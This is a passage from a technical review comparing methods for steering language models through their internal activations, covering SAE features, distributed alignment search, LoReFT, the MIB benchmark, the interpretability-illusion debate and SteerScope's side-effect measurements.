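where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without it.

In practice, p affects the score far more than r does. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank lower than 100th, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the factor (1 − r/V) is at least 0.999. An output score of 0.8 therefore means the model would continue the neutral opening with one particular listed word about 80% of the time.

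Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the difference. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it moderately did almost nothing, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its best-matching tokens are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

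Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores. Few scored high on both, and those few tended to produce words that go with the concept instead of the concept itself. For instance, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

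Results from the late layers alone are the best evidence that the output score is useful beyond this sorting of layers. Steered texts of 20 tokens in these layers averaged about 0.8 words from the feature's list. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is somewhat circular because the output score already measures how readily a feature produces words from the same list.

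*AxBench* is a better test, since its judge looks for the labelled concept and never sees the list. Arad and colleagues used the 1,000 concepts for Gemma-2-9B and dropped those whose feature had a low output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
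| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Filtering the features raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own rerun without filtering. The two- to threefold improvement they describe holds only against the scores from Wu and colleagues, which were far lower than those Arad and colleagues got with unfiltered features.

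Several changes could explain why the rerun scored higher. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, and drew different instructions. It also averaged each mark over the replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. As described, the edit also passes the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer without adding the error back, but that change would be more likely to lower the score.

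Another problem with the ReFT-r1 comparison is that the filtered SAE average covers only the concepts that passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 average covers all of them. Concepts with a strong output feature may be easy for every method, since many of them are probably concrete words like "hair". A fair test would score ReFT-r1 on the same filtered concepts.

Filtering also doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose feature was dropped, because Arad and colleagues didn't look for better features to replace the ones that failed. Their method still avoids wasted effort and takes little compute. The output score takes about 6 seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day. The score might wrongly reject features for a writing style, such as hedging, because no list of 20 tokens describes it well.

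### Labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?*, Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark replaced the automatic labels with labels that people had written. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure matches tags to features:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Predict that the post has the tag if this share is above a threshold.
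2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, and score the match between 0 and 1 at the best threshold.
3. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The match score is a variant of F1, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy:

match = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN).

TP counts correct predictions of the tag, FP counts posts the feature wrongly flags, and FN counts tagged posts it misses. Ordinary F1 has w = 1. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a setting that makes w about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so false positives lower the score more than they do in ordinary F1.

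Suppose 50 of 5,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature flags 40 of them and 20 other posts, and a second flags 25 of them and 1 other post. The first feature has the higher ordinary F1 score, 0.73 to 0.66. With w = 10, which counts each false positive ten times, the second scores higher, 0.59 to 0.28. The researchers reason that users often leave a tag off a post that mentions the topic only in passing, so a good feature should respond mainly to posts that focus on the topic.

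They then clamped each selected feature in Gemma-2-9B, at layer 17 or layer 32, and scored replies to 20 instructions as *AxBench* does. For each feature, they tried 20 strengths, chose the one that scored best on 15 of the instructions, and scored it on the other 5. They repeated this with different splits. They had tuned the procedure only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were a fair test of whether it generalises.

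SAE features scored much higher than Wu and colleagues had reported, though prompting remained better. On several forums, the features matched the published LoRA scores of about 0.6.

With the "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned a decent score of 1.5. With the "China" feature active, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0. The judge made mistakes, such as giving no credit for the concept "Spain" when the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, so some features' scores are probably too low.

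### How far the Stack Exchange reply goes

The match with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two methods' scores come from different concepts. The LoRA scores come from Neuronpedia concepts such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", and the SAE scores come from simple tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test it on them.

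The reply is more convincing when SAE features and prompting are compared on the same tags, which avoids this problem. With Neuronpedia's labels, prompting was much better than SAE features at introducing the concept. With the tags, the gap in the concept score mostly closed. Easier concepts should help both methods, so the gap probably narrowed in large part because the features matched their labels better. The remaining gap in the overall score must then come mostly from fluency and from following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage".

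The selection procedure also makes the result look better, because it keeps only the 50 best matches it finds and so leaves tags with no good feature out of the average. Jørgensen and Hansen found that many of the concepts an SAE represents well can be steered, whereas *AxBench* tested whether a given concept can be steered, however well the SAE represents it.

An additional test separated the effect of feature choice from that of labeling by comparing the selected features with random ones, using Neuronpedia's original labels for both. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, so part of the gain comes from feature selection alone.

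The output score made only a modest difference, even though Arad and colleagues found a large gain at layer 20. Perhaps the matching procedure had already removed most of the bad features. It requires a feature to be active on a good share of a post's tokens, and a feature that stays active throughout a text about baseball may suit steering at every token. When Wu and colleagues chose features from examples, one strongly activated token was enough to count as a detection. This difference could explain why choosing features by what they detect worked in one study and failed in the other, but nobody has tested it directly.

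The result may also depend on the model, since the same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

### A missing feature, a wrong label or a wrong strength

When an SAE feature steers a model badly, the dictionary may have no direction for the concept, the label may not describe what the feature does, or the edit may be too strong or too weak. Each problem needs a different fix, and an average score doesn't show which one occurred.

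Strength is the least likely explanation for the poor *AxBench* results. Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. The finer search could still have helped, because the settings that Wu and colleagues list for clamping jump from 10 to 20 to 40 times the feature's maximum activation, and a narrow useful range could lie in between. However, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were largely consistent with the original ones. If strength had been the main problem, these features should have improved as well. (They came from less sparse SAEs than the selected features, but sparsity made little difference in a separate test.)

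Wrong labels explain more. A label can be wrong about what the feature detects, or right about that but wrong about what the feature produces. Choosing features by examples fixes only the first error, and it did not improve steering in *AxBench*. The output score addresses the second, but it compares the feature's effect with a list of tokens instead of the label. A researcher can check the label itself by steering with the feature and reading the replies. If the replies are fluent but consistently about something other than what the label describes, the feature works and the label is wrong.

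Missing features are the most serious problem for SAEs, and neither reply to *AxBench* tested for them. Both measured how well existing features steer, but a developer usually starts from a behaviour and needs a feature for it. Anything the dictionary lacks ends up in the reconstruction error, which clamping adds back unchanged, so tuning cannot change it.

An SAE's training data seems to affect how useful its features are for editing. In *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, researchers trained SAEs on text from a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Editing the model's activations with these SAEs' features worked nearly as well as editing them with directions computed using knowledge of how the model does the task. This suggests that an SAE trained on the right text can learn the directions needed for steering, at least for a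 narrow task.

SAEs also often split one concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, which suggests including these neighbours in the edit. Adding fixed amounts of several features from one layer is equivalent to adding a single vector, so the edit is still rank-1, but it is no longer as simple as one feature with one label.

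To check whether an SAE is missing a feature for a concept, a researcher can compute a difference-in-means vector for that concept at the same layer. If the vector steers well and no feature or small group of features does, the model represents the concept in a usable way but the SAE has failed to capture it. If neither works at any reasonable strength, the layer may be the problem, in which case replacing the SAE would not help.

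## The case for learning a low-rank subspace

An SAE's dictionary may lack the direction a researcher needs, so supporters of learned subspaces start from the behaviour. They collect examples of what the model should do, then train a few directions until an edit along them produces that behaviour. If concepts don't correspond to heads, neurons or dictionary features, a search that isn't limited to those units has a better chance of finding them.

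The directions are the rows of an r × d matrix R, where d is the dimension of the activation and the rank r is usually far smaller. The rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so for an activation h, Rh gives its r coordinates in the subspace. The transpose Rᵀ maps such coordinates back to a d-dimensional vector.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to test explanations of how a network does a task. The explanation takes the form of a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables. DAS looks for the subspace that holds one of these variables:

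1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the activation at the same place in both runs.
2. Replace the base's coordinates in the subspace with the source's, and leave the rest of the base's activation alone.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the causal model's output when the same variable is swapped there.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the two outputs agree over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

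The swap in step 2 is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two hidden units and decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, the hidden activation is

h = p(0.94, 0.34) + q(−0.34, 0.94),

and the network answers "true" if the two coordinates add up to more than 1.8.

With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's makes both inputs true, so the causal model predicts "true". Replacing the base's first hidden unit with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network wrongly outputs "false".

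If we instead swap along the direction (0.94, 0.34), the source's coordinate of 1 replaces the base's coordinate of 0, so the new activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its entries sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true". The source (true, false) gives the same result, because its coordinate along that direction is also 1. The network answers "false" to both the base and this source on their own, so the swap has changed p without changing q.

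In a harder task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike in being matched or mismatched. Swaps along learned directions had the predicted effect up to 100% of the time. The best groups of neurons from a direct search managed 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions managed 73%. (These scores come from the examples used for training.)

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks. The search failed in small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. A search with enough spare dimensions can therefore find some control even in a network that has learned nothing.

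Plain DAS requires the researcher to try different subspace sizes by hand. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size as well.

### LoReFT and ReFT-r1

A swap needs a source input, and someone who wants a politer model may not have a suitable one for each prompt. *ReFT* (2024) replaces the source's coordinates with a learned formula. Its main method, LoReFT, is

h_new = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

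Rh is the activation's current coordinates in the subspace. The edit computes new coordinates, Wh + b, from the activation using a trained matrix W and r trained offsets b. Rᵀ converts the difference between the new and current coordinates into a full-width vector, which is added to the activation. This sets the coordinates in the subspace to exactly Wh + b and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

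Several common edits are special cases of LoReFT. If W equals R, the terms Wh and Rh cancel, and LoReFT adds the fixed vector Rᵀb, which is ordinary steering. If W and b are both zero, it removes the component of h that lies in the subspace. If only W is zero, it clamps the subspace coordinates to fixed values. Training can produce any of these edits or something between them.

The size and sign of the push can also depend on the input. This might help with behaviours where a fixed vector moves many inputs the wrong way, although a rank-1 edit still moves every input along the same line.

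ReFT-r1, the jointly trained direction from *AxBench*, is a one-direction relative of LoReFT. During training, it adds the direction to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the text already activates it, and adjusts the direction to make replies with the concept more likely. After training, ReFT-r1 just adds the vector to the stream.

The methods differ in how much they train and in the labels they need. For a stream of 4,096 numbers:

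| Method | Numbers trained per edit | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one direction | 4,096 | a causal model, and pairs of inputs with the output it predicts after each swap |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 32,772 | inputs with the desired outputs |
| ReFT-r1 | about 4,096 | instructions with replies that express the concept |

LoReFT trains 2rd + r parameters, because R and W each have rd entries and b has r. R has somewhat less freedom than this suggests, since its rows must stay perpendicular. Even at rank 1, LoReFT trains about twice as many parameters as a steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that a rank of 4 or more is often enough.

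On eight common-sense tasks, LoReFT raised LLaMA-7B's average accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA, which trained about 27 times as many parameters. On arithmetic word problems, LoReFT scored 42.6%, below LoRA's 46.9%. LoReFT edits activations at only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and *ReFT* suggests that the effect fades as the model writes out a long solution.

LoReFT also worked for open-ended writing. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, and a judge model compared its replies with those of an older OpenAI model. The judge preferred Llama's replies 85.6% of the time after training with LoReFT and 80.9% of the time after full fine-tuning. With only 1,000 training examples, LoReFT still reached 81.9%.

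However, "low-rank" describes each edit, and LoReFT makes edits in many places. In the common-sense tests, it trained about 2 million parameters, 0.031% as many as LLaMA-7B has. That is enough for a rank-8 edit in each of the model's 32 layers. These results show that small learned edits can have a large effect together, but they don't show much about what a single edit can do.

### When one direction is too few

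A single direction can't capture some concepts, however well it is chosen. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, and a similar one for months, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

A concept with two coordinates may still be two separate one-dimensional features, as a place's latitude and longitude might be. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle meets this test because one coordinate always carries information about the other. At the far right, for instance, the height has to be zero.

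No single added vector can move every day of the week to the next if the days lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is outside the circle and about 18 degrees back towards Wednesday. Moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding (0, −0.87).

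A vector can still push the model towards one chosen day, but it can't move every starting day to the next one, because that operation is a rotation. LoReFT with rank 2 can represent this rotation exactly. If the rows of R span the plane of the circle and the circle is centred on zero, the solution is b = 0 and W = QR, where Q rotates by one-seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees).

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also appear to use the circles to solve problems that require counting forward through the days or months. Engels and colleagues support this with experiments that edit the circles directly.

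Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs, but they could not have found them from a single SAE feature. Covering a circle with only two dictionary directions would require both to be active at once, which the training penalty discourages, so the SAE tends to learn many directions in the circle's plane instead. The researchers grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, then looked at the activations that each group could reconstruct.

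Points between the days are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues argue that the circle reflects continuous time, so a point between Monday and Tuesday has a meaning within the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether activations instead land between days because the preceding text shifts them. To distinguish these explanations, it takes excerpts that end in a weekday and swaps in each of the other days, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The answer matters less for interventions that swap one whole day for another.

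### The MIB benchmark

The broadest test of learned directions against other units comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. (Aaron Mueller also led the survey of units described earlier.) One part of the benchmark asks how well each method finds a named variable inside a model. It covers four models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B, and the following tasks:

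- **Multiple choice:** questions about the colour of an object, and easy school science questions. The variables are the position of the right answer and its letter.
- **Two-digit addition:** the variable is whether the ones digits carry.
- **Cities:** the variables are a city's continent, country and language.
- **Two names:** the model completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The variables are the position and identity of the repeated name.

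The researchers swap the variable as in DAS and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base carries a one and the source doesn't, so a successful swap of the carry makes the model answer 32 instead of 42. The city task also checks that changing one attribute doesn't change the others. For example, swapping the country should not change the answer to a question about the language.

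DAS was the only method that learned new directions from the causal model. For the plain coordinates, the SAE features and the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), the researchers trained a mask that chose which of them to swap. The baseline swapped the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

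| Method | Answer position (colour questions) | Continent | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Plain coordinates | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average score across layers on every variable in every model except the carry in Gemma-2 2B, where all the methods were at chance. No method did well on the carry in Llama either. These models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no linear direction captures.

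SAE features did no better than plain coordinates. Their average across layers was lower in all 16 comparisons, and at the best layer they scored higher in only three, each by one point. Both methods used the same kind of learned mask, so this is good evidence about the choice of basis. But the SAEs were general-purpose public ones, and an SAE trained on text from the task might have done better.

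DAS has a smaller advantage when researchers can choose the layer. On the science questions in Gemma-2 2B, swapping the letter of the answer worked 94% of the time with DAS at its best layer, 99% with plain coordinates and 100% with the whole activation. Late in the model, the whole activation contains the answer, so copying it is enough. DAS is more useful for variables that researchers have to separate from others, such as the answer's position.

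MIB tests whether swapping a task variable changes a short answer as predicted. It does not score fluency or test open-ended behaviour such as tone, refusal or persona. DAS also inserts coordinates that the model produced on a real input, while steering often pushes activations well beyond their usual range. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that learned directions are a good way to find a variable, but only indirect evidence that they are a good way to steer.

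### Adding a nonlinear step

A shared task based on MIB invited other groups to improve on these scores. One team entered the causal-variable part with two extensions of DAS that pass the learned features through a nonlinear function. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on the city task in Llama. The simpler extension raised the layer averages from 75 to 84 for the continent, from 58 to 70 for the country and from 63 to 72 for the language. Gains on the colour questions were at most four points, and the score for the carry fell from 54 to 53.

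The version trained with a small neural network did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. The added network may learn to compute the variable itself, in which case a high score would reflect that network more than the language model.

### The subspace illusion

A purely linear search can fail in a related way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that intervening on a learned direction can produce the predicted change in output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

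Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives the same output. The source and the base differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The new activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

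The output is the same as before, even though the unit that carries the signal still holds the base's value. The direction combines two units that are unrelated in the normal network. The first unit differs between the two inputs, so swapping along the direction also changes the second unit, which affects the output. Swapping only the first unit has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping only the second has no effect because its value is zero on both inputs.

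DAS could find such a direction because its training objective measures only whether the output is right. This could happen in many ways in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, that layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the two-names task. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, each meant to represent the position of the repeated name. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later components. A direction that really carries the signal should still work without that part. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

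| What they swapped | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and swapping the entire hidden layer did nothing useful, which suggests that this layer does not normally carry the signal. No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so for the residual-stream direction the researchers removed the part that three heads known to copy the name don't read. That direction kept nearly all of its effect. The researchers argue that the residual stream is generally safer to edit because all earlier updates at a token pass through it, so no signal can bypass the edit.

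Adding dimensions didn't remove the illusion, which was slightly stronger in subspaces with 100 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the output doesn't depend on the first unit, and movement along (0, −1, 2) doesn't change it either, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing the component along this direction from the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which makes the unit that carries the signal look like an illusion.

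The 1.8 figure depends on scale. The swap formula assumes directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length returns the output to 5. The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, which appears to be a mistake. But its main point still holds, because the suspicious direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and 2.6 without rescaling. At either scale, the test fails to single out the good direction in this network.

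This weakness arises because the network outputs a single number. Once we remove everything that doesn't affect the output, only one direction is left, whatever we started with. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so the test is more informative there.

The reply also disputes the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and note that they saw values around 85% in earlier work on a different model. A measure based on preferences can also exaggerate small effects. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half of its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three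 effects of this size would reliably change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found stronger effects with facts, such as making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These effects also disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction. However, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only returns the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

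More broadly, the reply rejects the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so a direction that includes some of this variation may still describe the network correctly. This seems right in general, but it doesn't show that the MLP direction in GPT-2 describes anything the model normally does.

The dispute matters less for steering than for explanation, since an edit can be useful even if it opens a new pathway. LoReFT can open one directly, because W determines what the edit reads and R determines where it writes. In the three-unit network, a rank-1 edit could read the first unit and set the second to half its value. This would double the output through a unit that is otherwise always zero. *ReFT* acknowledges that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or changing the strength of existing ones.

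A new pathway makes the edit's side effects harder to predict. Knowing how the model normally handles a concept is little help if the edit doesn't use that mechanism, so a researcher has to test the edit's effects on other tasks directly.

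## Whether smaller edits do less collateral damage

Supporters of editing small units expect an edit to do less harm if it changes fewer numbers. Feng and colleagues, for example, call whole-layer edits "overly intrusive" because they change many coordinates for no benefit.

The opposing view is that damage depends on how far the activation moves and in what direction. Adding 10 to one coordinate of the residual stream moves it by 10, which is farther than adding 0.1 to each of 4,096 coordinates, which moves it by 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. The number of coordinates an edit changes also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotated the axes so that one pointed along the added vector, the edit to 4,096 coordinates would change only one.

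### Comparing edits at equal effect

Almost any edit looks harmless at a low enough strength, so a fair test has to compare side effects at strengths where the methods change the target behaviour equally. Suppose two methods give these results:

| Strength | Method A: effect | Method A: damage | Method B: effect | Method B: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
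| 3 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

To get an effect of 0.4, a user does 0.01 damage with A and 0.04 with B. But a study that tests A at strength 3 and B at strength 1 would find that B does a ninth of the damage. The ratio of effect to damage would also favor B, at 20 against 13 for A, because damage in this example grows with the square of the strength, which makes every method look efficient at weak settings.

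Sometimes one method has a larger effect than another and does less damage. That also favours it, as long as lowering its strength wouldn't increase the damage.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built the SteerScope suite to measure these trade-offs. It covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen edit activations, and the other four are baselines that don't (two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning). The single-site methods edit the residual stream at layer 20.

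One of the 15 measures is the *AxBench* mark for how well replies express the concept. Three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, fluency, and exact instruction-following
- knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, and resistance to common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias
- the success rate of harmful requests, and the rate of refusing harmless ones

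For each of eleven side effects, the researchers measure how much worse the steered model scores than the unsteered one and divide the difference by the width of the scale. They then average the results. For example, a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 counts as 0.1 because the fluency scale is 2 points wide.

Side effects generally rose as concept expression increased. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, raised concept expression by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method produced stronger concept expression than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects.

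This result doesn't depend much on counting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and prompting stayed unbeaten under more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

However, being unbeaten doesn't mean winning everywhere. The prompt can be applied at only one strength, and A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly than that. SteerScope also includes a blunter prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. In a test on English instructions with the larger model, this prompt raised concept expression by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised concept expression almost as much, by 1.41, and lowered relevance by only 0.20, though its replies were a little less fluent.

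Some weak edits improved other abilities. On the smaller model, certain edits raised scores on the knowledge test, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An edit and its reverse change the same numbers by the same amounts, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the direction.

### Comparing units within SteerScope

The next table gives results on English instructions for 50 concepts. For each method, Yang and colleagues used the strength with the best *AxBench* score. All changes are on scales from 0 to 2, and a positive loss means the replies got worse.

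| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR (every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S-PSR (one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
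| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SAE feature, chosen by examples | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The two PSR methods offer the closest thing here to a test of granularity. PSR learns a steering direction and a gate that sets the steering strength at each token based on the current activation. A-PSR does this at every layer and S-PSR only at layer 20. A-PSR, the larger edit, had more effect and did less damage on both models. This is good evidence against the simple claim that changing fewer numbers does less harm.

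The gap may arise because many small interventions disturb the model less than one large one. But the choice of layer could also explain part of the gap, which is much wider on the smaller model. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through that model and 48% of the way through the larger one, so the single-layer method may have been applied at a poor layer.

Results from another method, HyperSteer, suggest that editing that layer doesn't have to cause losses as large as S-PSR's on the smaller model. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from the model's activations and a description of the concept. Like S-PSR, it edits only layer 20. Its concept gain of 0.79 was nearly the same as S-PSR's, but it lost only 0.34 in relevance and 0.16 in fluency.

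On the larger model, S-PSR, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 happen to have nearly equal concept gains, so we can compare these two side effects at matched effect. S-PSR and ReFT-r1 both add one learned direction at layer 20, yet ReFT-r1 lost nearly three times as much relevance. The size and site of the edit are the same, so the difference must come from training and S-PSR's gate.

LoReFT did about as much damage as S-PSR, although LoReFT edits four layers with four dimensions in each. LoReFT also edits only a few tokens of the prompt, while S-PSR can edit every token. Because the two methods differ in training, layers, dimensions and tokens, this comparison can't isolate the effect of any of them.

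Difference-in-means vectors and SAE features again differ only in how researchers find the direction. On the larger model, difference-in-means had more than twice the concept gain of either SAE method and a smaller fluency loss, but a larger relevance loss. We can't tell from these figures alone which does less damage for the same concept gain. A linear probe was better than the SAE feature chosen by its label on all three measures, with a gain of 0.23 and losses of 0.15 and 0.16.

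AUSteer appears safest in the table only because it had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues let it edit 10 coordinates, whereas Feng and colleagues searched up to 100 for each task. Choosing the strength by the best overall score also favours weak settings when no setting introduces the concept. The result doesn't show how much damage a small edit does once it is strong enough to work.

Most of SteerScope therefore compares ways of finding an edit. Yang and colleagues found that interventions trained by gradient descent tend to have better trade-offs than those built from averages or ready-made features.

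The cleaner evidence on unit size within a layer is still Izawa and colleagues' comparison of editing three attention heads with editing the whole attention output. At the same minimum coherence, editing only the three heads usually produced the trait more strongly. Leaving out heads can therefore help, although leaving out layers can hurt. Both results make sense if the effect depends on whether the omitted part was contributing to the behaviour.

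The collateral damage from an edit also depends on the inputs. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions, the difference-in-means vector kept its concept gain on the smaller model, but its relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while A-PSR's rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. A comparison matched in English may therefore give a different result in another language.

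### How far the activation moves

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) keeps the unit fixed, so it can show what the size of the push does on its own. It uses contrastive activation addition throughout, with one direction at one layer, and covers seven behaviours in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Raj measures the relative size of a push by η, the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Liu measured pushes on single neurons in nearly the same way.

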